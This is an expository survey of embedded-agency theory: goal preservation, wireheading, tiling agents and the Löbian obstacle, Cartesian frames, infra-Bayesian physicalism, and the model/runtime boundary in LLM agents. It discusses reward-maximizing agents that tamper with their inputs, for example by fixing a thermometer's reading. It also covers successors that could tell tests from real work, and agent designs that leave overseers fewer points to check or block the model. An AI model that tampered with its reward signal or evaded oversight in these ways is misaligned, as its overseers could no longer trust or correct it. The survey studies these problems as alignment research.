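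Whether it does so depends on how it values the future. Suppose the agent discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, so a constant utility of 1 per step is worth 10 in total. If it keeps playing well, it earns 0.6 per step on average, worth 6. If it rewrites its goal, it will stop caring about chess and play moves that its original utility function would score at 0.1 per step, worth 1. There are three ways for it to compare these futures:

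| Value function | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Scores each step with the utility function it will have by then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Uses its present utility function, but assumes that rewriting won't change its behavior | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Uses its present utility function and predicts how rewriting would change its behavior | 6 | 1 |

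The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it may do so by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function.

Hibbard proved earlier that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for realistic agents, essentially every optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which gives a designer more assurance. The agent needs no penalty for changing itself, so it can still accept changes that make it faster without affecting what it does.

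The proof assumes that the agent's percepts don't depend on its modifications, which means that nobody else can read its code. In one simulated game, a trader offers a robot goods worth $100 for goods worth $1. The trader hands over the goods only if it finds a short program in a particular part of the robot's memory that commits the robot to the deal. A robot that writes this program into its memory gains $99. A time-limited version of AIXI running on the robot can never do this, because it controls only its output and not the rest of its memory. An agent whose code others can read may therefore have good reasons to change it, and the theorem doesn't cover such changes.

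### Utility over the world

A realistic agent whose goal is to receive high rewards has no reason to rewrite that goal, but it will still use the delusion box. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the inner reward $\check{r}$, which reflects the true state $s$ of the world, from the reward the agent observes, $r = d_s(\check{r})$. Without delusion, the two are equal. An agent that maximizes $r$ will look for a state in which $d_s$ returns the maximum reward whatever $\check{r}$ is. The obvious remedy is to give the agent a utility function over states of the world.

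Hibbard shows how an agent might use one when it has to learn what the world is like. It first finds the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$, taking into account how simple the model is. It then averages the utility over the hidden histories $z$ that the model considers possible:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs in his model of the world rather than about what he sees, so he would avoid a delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

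Suppose a robot has to keep a greenhouse warm at night. With an accurate thermometer, it succeeds on 90% of nights. If it sets the thermometer to read 20 degrees permanently, it can't tell when to turn on the heating and succeeds on 50%. An agent that maximizes readings gives the altered thermometer a perfect score. Hibbard's agent scores the altered thermometer at 0.5 and the accurate one at 0.9, so it doesn't alter the thermometer.

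Hibbard supports his approach with two worked examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. The approach also needs some prior knowledge of the world. Before the agent has a model, the designer has to describe what matters, for example with text or pictures. The agent then looks for something in its model that fits the description, and it has no usable goal if nothing fits.

Soares shows that this can be hard even for a simple, objective goal. Suppose an agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent's model of the world is a program that predicts the agent's observations, and somebody has to work out which parts of the program represent carbon atoms. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem.

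The agent's concepts may also change as it learns. If it starts with a model made of atoms and later finds that quantum mechanics predicts better, the new model may contain nothing that exactly matches the old definition. Something in it will roughly correspond to atoms, but with borderline cases, and an agent that searches hard for high scores may find them. A better model of physics could therefore leave the agent unsure what it is trying to make. Peter de Blanc made a first attempt at this problem in 2011, and Soares still considered it open in 2015.

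Assumption 7 fails. Hardened AIXI can learn to account for scrambled actions, and a realistic agent has no reason to rewrite its goals as long as nobody else can read its code. But an agent that maximizes observed reward has a strong incentive to tamper with its inputs. Replacing the reward with a utility function over the world removes that incentive only if the agent can still identify what its goal refers to as its model of the world changes. There is no known general method for doing this.

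## Trusting a later self: the agent that builds its successor

An agent that plans ahead relies on later versions of itself to carry out most of its plan. The eighth Cartesian assumption is that these later selves will pursue the same goal and reason just as well. An embedded agent has more reason to doubt this than a Cartesian one, because it can rewrite its own program or build a new agent to take over its work.

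### What backward induction takes for granted

Backward induction finds the best acts for the last step first, and then treats them as the acts the agent will perform. The agent with the lever and the button, for example, pulled the lever first because it could use what it learned from that pull. Suppose instead that its later self will draw the wrong lesson, pressing the button if the lever paid and pulling the lever again if it didn't. Pulling first is then worth only

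$$0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.76 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 1.445$$

which is less than the 1.52 it would get by pressing the button twice.

A later self with a different goal can do the same kind of damage. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent keeps its goal as long as its current utility function doesn't favor modifications, a condition noted in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018).

The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses the best act. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops this assumption and shows that losses can then grow exponentially. Suppose an agent discounts each step by a factor of 0.9 and overlooks any loss worth less than 0.01 today. A loss of 1 that is 44 steps away is worth slightly less than 0.01 today, so the agent may accept a rewrite that leads to it. Without the rewrite, its later self would notice the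 loss in time to avoid it.

Even an agent that keeps its goal may want its later self to decide differently, like the CDT agent that binds itself in advance to take one box. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) works out that a CDT agent at time $t$ would choose a successor that does whatever would have been best according to causal counterfactuals constructed at $t$. The successor therefore still takes both boxes if the predictor examined the original agent before $t$.

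### Successors one cannot predict

Backward induction requires an agent to calculate what its later self will do. Fallenstein and Soares (2015) argue in *Vingean Reflection* that this is impossible when the later self is smarter, because an agent that could predict its successor's every act would already be as smart as the successor. Someone who writes a chess program that plays better than they do can't predict its moves, although they may have good reason to expect it to win. Fallenstein and Soares use the term Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for reasoning about a smarter successor without predicting its individual acts.

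A reflective oracle doesn't help with this. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski points out that the oracle lets a program look ahead to the output of any other program, including a later version of itself. An agent can easily trust a successor when it can foresee everything the successor will do.

Fallenstein and Soares study agents that act only on formal proofs. They don't expect real agents to work this way, but they consider proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. A proof can show that everything a successor does will be safe without showing what it will do.

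### The Löbian obstacle

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a simple case. Somebody asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. It can read the other program's source code. The designer wants every program in every chain of successors to accept the chocolate. A program is "good" if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

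The obvious design is a program that accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor $Y$ if and only if a system $T$, such as Peano arithmetic, proves that $Y$ is good. Suppose somebody offers this program an exact copy of itself. Can $T$ prove that the copy is good?

1. The copy accepts the chocolate, as its code shows.
2. The copy accepts a successor $Y$ only if $T$ proves that $Y$ is good. The original program doesn't know which successors the copy will be offered.
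3. To show that the copy will accept only good ones, $T$ must therefore prove, for every $Y$, "if $T$ proves that $Y$ is good, then $Y$ is good".
4. Let $Y$ be a program that refuses the chocolate. If $T$ proves the sentence in step 3 for this $Y$, then by Löb's theorem $T$ also proves that $Y$ is good.
5. But $T$ can prove from the code of $Y$ that it isn't good, so $T$ would be inconsistent.

A consistent $T$ therefore can't prove that the copy is good, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The program can accept a successor that takes the chocolate and refuses all successors of its own, because $T$ can prove directly that this successor is good, but it can't accept one that uses its own standard for accepting successors. A designer who believes that $T$ proves only truths can conclude that the copy is good, but $T$ can't prove this about itself.

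The obvious way out is to give the first program more axioms than its successor. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and so on:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \{\,\Box_{T_n}\varphi \to \varphi \ \text{ for every sentence } \varphi\,\}$$

A program that uses $T_5$ can accept a successor that uses $T_4$, which can accept one that uses $T_3$. The fifth successor uses $T_0$ and can't approve another program of the same kind. Starting with $T_{100}$ only postpones this. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, although an agent usually builds a successor to get something more capable.

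### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* and described two constructions that avoid the obstacle. A design "tiles" if agents with that design approve successors that share it.

One approach uses a sequence of systems in which system $n$ trusts system $n+1$ on the condition that no number up to $n$ encodes a proof that standard set theory is inconsistent. A computer can check this condition for any given $n$, so each system trusts the next. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that the condition holds for every $n$, and this prevents a contradiction. Each system is still weaker than the one before it, but the sequence never ends. The approach depends on a fact about set theory that has nothing to do with the agent's work.

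The other construction, Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", lets every generation use the same system. It adds a symbol $\kappa$, which stands for some unspecified whole number, and a limited rule of trust:

$$\kappa > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \Box\varphi(\kappa) \ \Rightarrow\ \varphi(\kappa - 1)$$

Suppose every agent requires a proof that all will be well for the next $\kappa$ steps. Its successor will have such a proof, and a rule lets the agent conclude from this that all will be well for $\kappa - 1$ steps after the handover. The handover itself is one more step, which brings the total to $\kappa$, so the agent approves the successor. The rule is safe when $\kappa$ is 0, because it then permits no conclusions. It is therefore safe when $\kappa$ is 1, and so on for every whole number. However, the agent can never prove that all will be well forever, though someone outside the system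 can.

Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 why an agent should not trust itself without limit. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but puts it off whenever it can prove that a later self will press it. If the agent fully trusted its own proofs, it could reason that tomorrow's self will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Either way, the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Tomorrow's self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Parametric polymorphism avoids it because each delay uses up one of the $\kappa$ steps.

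Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledge that they only partly solved the underlying problem and had no satisfactory criterion for agents that reason with probabilities.

### A proof that proofs will exist

Payor's repair changes what a program has to prove about its successor. He defines a new kind of goodness, $G$:

$$G(X) \iff X \text{ accepts the chocolate, and } \Box G(Y) \text{ for every } Y \text{ that } X \text{ accepts}$$

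Under the old definition, a good program's successors had to be good. Now they only have to be provably good. Let program $B$ accept the chocolate, and accept $Y$ if and only if $T$ proves $G(Y)$. To show that $B$ itself is good in the new sense, $T$ has to prove

$$\Box G(Y) \to \Box G(Y)$$

for every $Y$, which is trivial. So $T$ proves $G(B)$, and $B$ accepts a copy of itself. It also accepts the original program and every successor that the original accepted.

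One reader objected that a self-referential definition can have many solutions, so $B$ might distrust programs that use a different one. The reader withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent.

The result is exact but narrow. $B$ knows that its successors will have proofs, but this guarantees that the chain keeps accepting chocolate only if those proofs are correct, which the designer still has to assume from outside. $B$ also rejects a program that accepts successors when it can prove that a proof of their goodness exists, because $T$ can't infer "$G(Y)$ is provable" from "it is provable that $G(Y)$ is provable". Payor calls the repair brittle and says that the idea is at least 13 years old. He hopes that it reflects a general principle, but acknowledges that it may work only because the successor searches for proofs in the same way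 as its predecessor.

### Trusting one's later probabilities

Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach, as he explains in a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, because he thinks results about probabilities can be strong enough and rest on less suspicious tricks. Most of this work starts from logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later prices. Let $\varphi_n$ be a statement that the inductor considers on day $n$, let $f(n)$ be some later day, and let $p$ be a probability. Then, in the limit,

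$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\varphi_n \cdot \mathrm{Ind}(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p)\big] \ \gtrsim\ p \cdot \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathrm{Ind}(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p)\big]$$

In the first expectation, $\varphi_n$ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. $\mathrm{Ind}$ is 0 if the later price is at most $p$, and rises quickly but continuously to 1 as the price goes above $p$. Dividing both sides by the second expectation shows that, when $p = 0.9$, if the inductor supposes it will later give the statement a probability above 0.9, it now gives the statement at least about 0.9.

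$\mathrm{Ind}$ has to be continuous because of statements such as "my price on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". With a sharp threshold, learning that the later price was above 50 cents would show this statement was false, so the inductor should not trust the price. The theorem avoids Löb's theorem because the inductor never has to accept that everything it will be certain of is true. For $p = 1$, the inequality holds trivially, since no price can exceed a dollar.

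The inductor trusts its later self without knowing what that self will conclude, as Vingean reflection requires. But the theorem covers only the same inductor after more computation, not a successor of a different design, and it holds only in the limit. Payor points out that adversaries may still distort an inductor's beliefs by a finite amount, so the beliefs need not be sensible on any given day.

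Trusting one's later beliefs is also different from trusting one's later choices. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited result about choices for an agent that acts on a logical inductor's expectations. For any efficient program that outputs acts without observing anything, the agent eventually stops expecting to gain by handing the program control for a fixed number of steps, under certain assumptions. The proof extends the agent's trust one step at a time, and each step adds a small error, so the proof doesn't work if the number of steps keeps growing. The agent may then refuse a long but worthwhile plan, much as the one-step agent refuses to jump in "sink or swim". The result also doesn't cover programs that respond to what they observe, because the agent has to be able to work out the program's acts in advance.

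### When an agent leaves itself alone

Demski wrote *Understanding Trust* with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned paper that extends their work, the main theorem is about an agent that uses the original form of updateless decision theory, in which it chooses one output at a time. Let $\pi(o)$ be the agent's response to observation $o$. For every self-modifying act $a_m$,

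$$\mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi(o) = a_m) \ \le\ \max_{a\ \text{ordinary}} \mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi(o) = a)$$

In other words, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The argument is as follows.

1. A self-modifying act is worth exactly as much as some ordinary act now, combined with the response that the modification imposes in some other situation.
2. No such combination is worth more than the best one available.
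3. The agent expects to do at least as well as the best combination if the response in the other situation comes from maximizing over both choices together.
4. Maximizing over that response alone would pick the same one, and the agent already knows that it will choose this way. So the best ordinary act is worth at least as much as the modification.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are assumptions, and the theorem also assumes that the agent is logically omniscient. These assumptions rule out some cases in which self-modification clearly helps. Suppose the agent that asks for $10 or $20 has to ask in the morning and again in the evening, with no memory of its first request, and gets the money only if the amounts match. As in the version with the coin, it may ask for $10 each time because it expects to ask for $10 the other time. A rewrite that makes it ask for $20 both times is worth $20. Step 4 fails here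 because the best combination contains a request for $20, but the agent chooses each request separately and settles on $10. The theorem therefore shows that an agent has no reason to modify itself if it already trusts itself to coordinate, but it doesn't show how the agent could come to have that trust.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens step 3. If the agent expects its own maximization to fall short of the best combination by at most $\varepsilon$, modifying itself can look better than its best ordinary act by at most $\varepsilon$. With a boundedly rational inductive agent in place of the omniscient one, the average size of this advantage shrinks to zero over time. The drawback is a further assumption that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in the other, which is strange because the same program makes both choices.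 The paper offers ways to avoid this assumption, one of which requires the agent to explore.

Demski's *understanding trust project update* (2026) describes his paper *Communication & Trust*, in which every act has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. The earlier paper treated self-modifying acts as a separate class whose effects were known and certain. The new approach fits an embedded agent much better, since a robot that enters a radioactive room may accidentally change its program. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, he now offers to work with students on when one logical inductor should trust a different one. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI.

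### Evidence in place of proof

Engineers usually test whether a new program is better than the old one rather than prove it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's self-improving program, as Hibbard describes it, switches to a new version only if it can prove that the new version has a strictly higher value. Recent systems that edit their own code use test scores instead. On this view, the Löbian obstacle is a problem only for agents that require such a proof, and nobody would build one.

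However, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a coding agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well its later modifications will turn out. They instead judge an agent by the scores of its descendants. This is a sensible improvement, but someone has to build and test the descendants first.

Small risks also add up over many self-modifications. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains that he is interested in something like proof because no self-modification should carry a significant independent chance of disaster. If each of 1,000 modifications has an independent 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance that all of them go well is about 37%.

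One of Payor's readers suggested letting the risk shrink over successive generations. If it starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total stays below 2%. But testing alone can hardly establish such low risks. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below $r$, one needs about $3/r$ tests without a failure, or roughly 160 million for the twentieth generation.

More tests don't help if the successor will face situations unlike any of the tests. If a thousand successors in a row have behaved well, but none of them could tell a test from real work, their record is weak evidence about a successor that can. To apply the record to the new case, the agent needs a reason to think the difference doesn't matter, and it can't get that reason from the record. Payor raises a similar question about probabilities in general, asking why anyone should trust that a given distribution is sensible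 on questions of safety.

I think the objection defeats the demand for proof but not the need for an argument that covers new cases. Proofs cover only what their axioms describe, and Yudkowsky concedes that first-order logic is a poor fit for most real environments outside a computer chip.

Assumption 8 survives with a repair, but only for a later self that is much like the present one. A proof-based agent can accept a copy of itself, and a logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs without knowing in advance what they will be. But someone outside has to vouch for the agent's axioms, the inductor's trust is reliable only in the limit, and the theorems about choices assume much of the coordination they are meant to establish. No known result establishes when an agent should trust a successor that reasons in a new and more powerful way.

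## Where the agent ends: Cartesian frames and physicalist models

The ninth Cartesian assumption is that it is settled in advance which part of the world is the agent and which events are its acts and percepts. Physics contains no such division. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* points out that a person is a collection of atoms no different in kind from the atoms outside. A theory of embedded agents can let the boundary vary, or it can describe the world without a boundary and then look for the agent.

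### Rows, columns and worlds

Suppose Anna is leaving home on a day when it may rain, and she can take an umbrella or leave it behind. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, writes this as a matrix:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |
| Leave it | No umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |

The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the environment's, and each entry is a possible world. A Cartesian frame is any matrix of this kind, finite or infinite. Formally, it consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that gives a world for every pair:

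$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

The frame has no built-in acts or percepts, so Garrabrant defines substitutes. Let $S$ be a set of worlds, such as those in which Anna has an umbrella.

- The agent can ensure $S$ if some row lies entirely inside $S$.
- It can prevent $S$ if some row lies entirely outside $S$.
- It controls $S$ if it can do both.
- It observes $S$ if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it has an option that gives the same world as $a_0$ whenever $S$ comes true and the same world as $a_1$ whenever it doesn't.

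Anna controls whether she has an umbrella, but not whether it rains. She can't observe the rain either, because neither row means "take the umbrella if it rains and leave it otherwise". If she can look out of the window first, the matrix gets two more rows:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it only if it rains | Umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |
| Take it only if it is sunny | No umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |

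She now observes the rain, although nothing in the model is a percept. Each row is a whole policy, as in updateless choice.

If a frame has at least one column, its agent can't both observe and control the same thing. Suppose it could do both for some $S$. Since the agent can prevent $S$ and can also ensure it, in any given column some option $a_0$ makes $S$ false and some option $a_1$ makes $S$ true. Since it observes $S$, it also has an option $a$ that copies $a_0$ if $S$ comes true and $a_1$ if it doesn't. If $a$ makes $S$ true in that column, it must give the same world as $a_0$, but $S$ is false in that world. If $a$ makes $S$ false, it must give the same world as $a_1$, but $S$ is true in that world. For example, to both observe and control whether she takes the umbrella, Anna would need an option like "take the umbrella if and only if I don't take it".

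"Observing" a fact here means being able to make one's choice depend on it. Oddly, a bystander with only one option observes everything, because every conditional plan comes down to that option. Now suppose we add a third column, in which a meteor destroys the earth before Anna is born. Every row then contains the same meteor world, so no row can lie entirely inside a set that another row lies entirely outside. Anna therefore controls nothing, not even whether she has an umbrella, though she can still ensure that she has one if there is no meteor.

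### One world, many frames

The possible worlds don't determine the frame. If we swap the rows and columns, the weather becomes the agent and Anna becomes its environment, and all the definitions still apply.

Suppose Anna is walking with Ben, who can also bring an umbrella. Let $x$ be her choice, $y$ his choice and $z$ the weather, and let $f(x, y, z)$ be the resulting world. This one function gives several frames, which differ in what the agent can do about the fact that at least one of the two has an umbrella:

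| Agent | Rows | Columns | "At least one umbrella" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $x$ | $y$ and $z$ | She can ensure it but not prevent it |
| Anna and Ben together | $x$ and $y$ | $z$ | They control it |
| The weather | $z$ | $x$ and $y$ | It can neither ensure nor prevent it |

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, call Anna a multiplicative subagent of the pair, because the pair's options are combinations of hers and Ben's. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options, like Anna after she has promised to leave her umbrella at home. They prove that every subagent arises from an additive step followed by a multiplicative one. The larger agent first commits to some of its options, and the subagent is then one member of the team that chooses among them. The agent can therefore be a company in one frame, its sales department in another and an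 assistant in that department in a third.

Moving a choice from the agent to the environment can also represent the passing of time. In chess, Alice's first move can't depend on Bob's reply, so in a frame that covers all her moves, she doesn't observe the reply. If a new frame puts her first move in the environment, she can observe the reply when she chooses her later moves.

The frame also depends on how finely we describe the world. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone may ask for chocolate or not, and the kitchen has either apples or oranges, with or without chocolate, which gives the frame four columns. If we describe each world only by how much the person enjoys the snack, and they enjoy apples and oranges equally, columns that differ only in the fruit become identical. Merging them leaves two columns and loses nothing that matters to the decision.

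Frames preserve much of the Cartesian picture. Within a frame, "Anna could have stayed dry" means that another row in the same column contains a world where she is dry. But the claim is true only relative to that frame, and in the bystander's frame nobody could have done anything else.

This does not solve the five-and-ten problem. In a deterministic world, only one entry of the matrix ever happens, and a frame takes the others as given. Garrabrant and colleagues make this assumption explicit by treating the agent's free choice among acts as their most basic building block. Writing down the frame already requires doing what Demski and Garrabrant called most of the work.

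The theory also has no rule for choosing a frame. Its definition of an agent applies to the weather as well as it does to Anna, and its definitions don't distinguish a boundary around a person from one around half a person and a lamp post. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and expected utility for later work. Adding them would reopen the dispute between CDT and EDT, because the theory would then need a rule for whether the probabilities of the columns may depend on the row.

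### Looking for oneself in the world

Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts without a boundary between agent and world. On AXRP, Kosoy begins the case for it with how AIXI's hypotheses differ from physicists'. A physical theory describes fields and particles, but AIXI has to predict what its camera will show, so it needs both the laws of physics and a bridge rule that translates the state of the world into pixels. The bridge rule may well be more complicated than the laws.

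Describing the world in terms of pixels also makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. For example, AIXI has to consider the hypothesis that physics is normal until every pixel goes black, as when somebody throws a towel over the camera, and that a constant of nature then changes. If this exception adds ten bits to the program, the hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the agent saw before the towel covered the camera counts against it. A physicist would give it far less weight, because specifying one camera in terms of particles takes an enormously long description.

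A Cartesian agent also can't reason about where it came from. People favor the theory of evolution partly because it explains why they exist, but AIXI simply assumes its own existence.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) replaces predictions of percepts with joint beliefs about physics and computation. A hypothesis, like other infra-Bayesian beliefs, is a set of probability distributions. These distributions are over pairs $(y, x)$, where $x$ is a complete state of the physical world and $y$ is a table listing what every program outputs. The agent works out which programs the world runs and looks for its own source code among them. If the world runs that code on certain inputs, the agent expects to see those inputs.

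To do this, the agent needs a test for whether the world runs a program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If a calculator displays the answer, or someone lays out 63 tiles in seven rows of nine, the world fits only tables in which 7 × 9 is 63. If nothing depended on the answer, tables with 16 or 42 would fit equally well, and the world would not have run the computation.

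The bridge transform makes this precise. It extends each pair $(y, x)$ with a set $\alpha$ of tables that the physical world doesn't tell apart. The world runs a program if all the tables in $\alpha$ agree on its output. A distribution over these triples belongs to the transform if it meets two conditions:

1. The true table $y$ is always in $\alpha$.
2. Take any rule for replacing one table with another. Apply it to $y$, discard the cases in which the new table is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The original hypothesis must still allow the result.

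Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. It believes that a certain lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. How likely can it be that the world doesn't run the program? Any probability the agent assigns to "the lamp is on and the program isn't running" has to remain allowed when the output changes, so it can be at most 0.2. For "the lamp is off and the program isn't running", the limit is 0.1. With $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the two distributions over the lamp,

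$$\max P(\text{not run}) = \sum_x \min\big(P_0(x), P_1(x)\big) = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$$

The world therefore runs the program with probability at least 0.7. If the output did not affect the lamp, the maximum would be 1.

The calculation works only because the agent leaves the program's output open. Kosoy and Appel note that if the agent used a single probability distribution, the transform would imply that nearly every program is running all the time.

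To compare policies, the agent considers what its code would do on each history it might have. It counts a history as real only if the world has run its code at every earlier stage of that history. It then supposes that the code follows a given policy on the real histories, and finds the worst expected loss. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative, since they had only one result to support it. They also checked that if the world consists of an agent and a separate environment, and nothing simulates the agent on histories that don't happen, a physicalist agent evaluates its policies exactly as a Cartesian one would.

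The theory keeps some boundaries. Kosoy and Appel still fix a list of acts and a list of observations, and the agent has to know its own source code. Someone also has to specify which program is the agent, although the line between agent and world no longer runs through physical space. Specifying a program is easier than drawing a line around a robot, at least if the program stays the same. If the agent rewrites itself, it is less clear which code to look for.

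Physicalism also offers an approach to the ontology identification problem, in which an agent that wants diamonds must identify them as its model of the world changes. Kosoy and Appel define the agent's goal in terms of computations. The designer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, and the agent counts a diamond as real if the world runs the computations that simulate it. The goal then keeps its meaning when the agent's own theory of physics changes. They leave open what to do if the designer's theory is random.

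### The more computation, the better

The main objection to physicalism is that it restricts what its agents can want. The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because closer inspection might always reveal some small process that depends on the program's output. The agent therefore always considers it possible that the world runs more programs than the evidence shows, and it plans for the worst case.

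Suppose an agent wants to stop the world from running a program that simulates someone in pain. Whatever the agent does, the program is running somewhere in the worst case, so the agent gains nothing by trying to stop it. Kosoy and Appel conclude that a loss function might as well satisfy the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs never makes things worse. The destruction of the universe is then always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can't be bad, however miserable its inhabitants. A selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst outcome and can't object to being copied. If its only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room, it can't prefer having neither to being in the red room, even if it hates red.

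People don't seem to have preferences like this, since they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Of the possible responses Kosoy and Appel list, they find it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists, because they had no reason to evolve that way. The formalism might also be wrong. Or perhaps no agent can ever be sure that death is the end, so someone who prefers death to a terrible life may expect something better afterwards. The last option is to accept the principle. Kosoy later called this problem the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange.

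*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the cases where the world runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows. An agent that uses it can want a program not to run. But with the original transform, describing the world in more detail never makes the agent's conclusions less precise. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 and pointed out that it destroys this property. They expected the change to harm the agent's ability to learn, but didn't prove that it would.

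### Bits on the world's tape

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring also give up acts and observations. To reach their definition, they first let the environment rewrite the agent's code and memory at every step, while a separate machine still runs the code. They then remove the separate machine, so that the world itself computes the agent. The agent is a stretch of tape in the machine that computes the world, and that machine uses it like any other memory.

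Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of that stretch at step $t$, $\rho$ the probabilities for how the world changes them, $u$ a utility function and $\gamma_t$ the weight of step $t$. The best agent is

$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}}{\arg\max}\ V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where $\Pi^{l}$ contains every initial program of at most $l$ bits. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every future act, but this one has a single maximum at the start. After that, the world simply runs.

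Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. With 10,000 bits, the designers can fill a square of 100 by 100 cells. Suppose the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside may destroy it, so the best square might contain machinery that detects and avoids them. The heart may drift out of the original square, and the boundary between agent and world may disappear after the first step.

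Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The formula ranks every pattern of $l$ bits, but it doesn't imply that the best one has beliefs, makes plans or represents itself. Orseau and Ring see this as an advantage, since the best program will deal with self-reference to whatever extent is useful. The formula is therefore a reasonable statement of what a designer wants, but it gives little help in finding such a program. Kosoy said on AXRP that the approach had problems and never really took off.

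The Cartesian boundary also reappears at the first step, where somebody chooses $\pi_1$ from a list and the formula treats that choice as free. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that only the people who write the initial program make a genuine choice, and that these programmers are themselves part of the world.

### The cut in current AI agents

Engineers who build agents from language models choose where to put the boundary between the model and its runtime, the ordinary software around it. In *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, Sainburg and Weinreb (2026) call this boundary the Cartesian cut. They describe a trained model that produces text, including requests to use tools, and a runtime that carries out those requests, stores memories, enforces permissions and determines when the agent stops. In a strongly Cartesian design, the model has information about the runtime's rules only if the runtime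 writes them into the model's input.

Cartesian frames also describe boundaries inside the control system well, such as the one between a model and its runtime. Suppose the runtime stops any task after three failed attempts. In a frame whose agent is the model alone, this rule belongs to the columns. If the company instead trains the model to judge for itself when to give up, the decision moves to the rows. The model alone can't ensure that a file gets deleted, because the runtime may refuse permission, but the model and runtime together can.

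The position of the cut has practical effects. Sainburg and Weinreb point out that small changes in the runtime's message format can make the same model reliable or erratic. A poor runtime can make a model look less capable than it is, and a minor fix can then enable abilities that nobody had tested. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) similarly attributes an agent's success and safety to the interaction of model and runtime, so a test of one combination is weak evidence about another.

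Sainburg and Weinreb compare three designs. In the first, only people can act and the model just advises them, which is easier to oversee but lets the model influence decisions through persuasion. The second keeps the present mixture. The third trains the model to handle memory, stopping and recovery itself, which may make it more robust but leaves fewer points where an outsider can check or block it. Sainburg and Weinreb expect designers to move toward the third as companies train models on the results of long tasks and the models take over what the runtime used to do. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) goes further and requires internal goals, identity and self-regulation for true agency.

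The designers have freedom only over the software. The model and the runtime both run on physical chips, and a fault on either side of the cut can corrupt the agent's actions.

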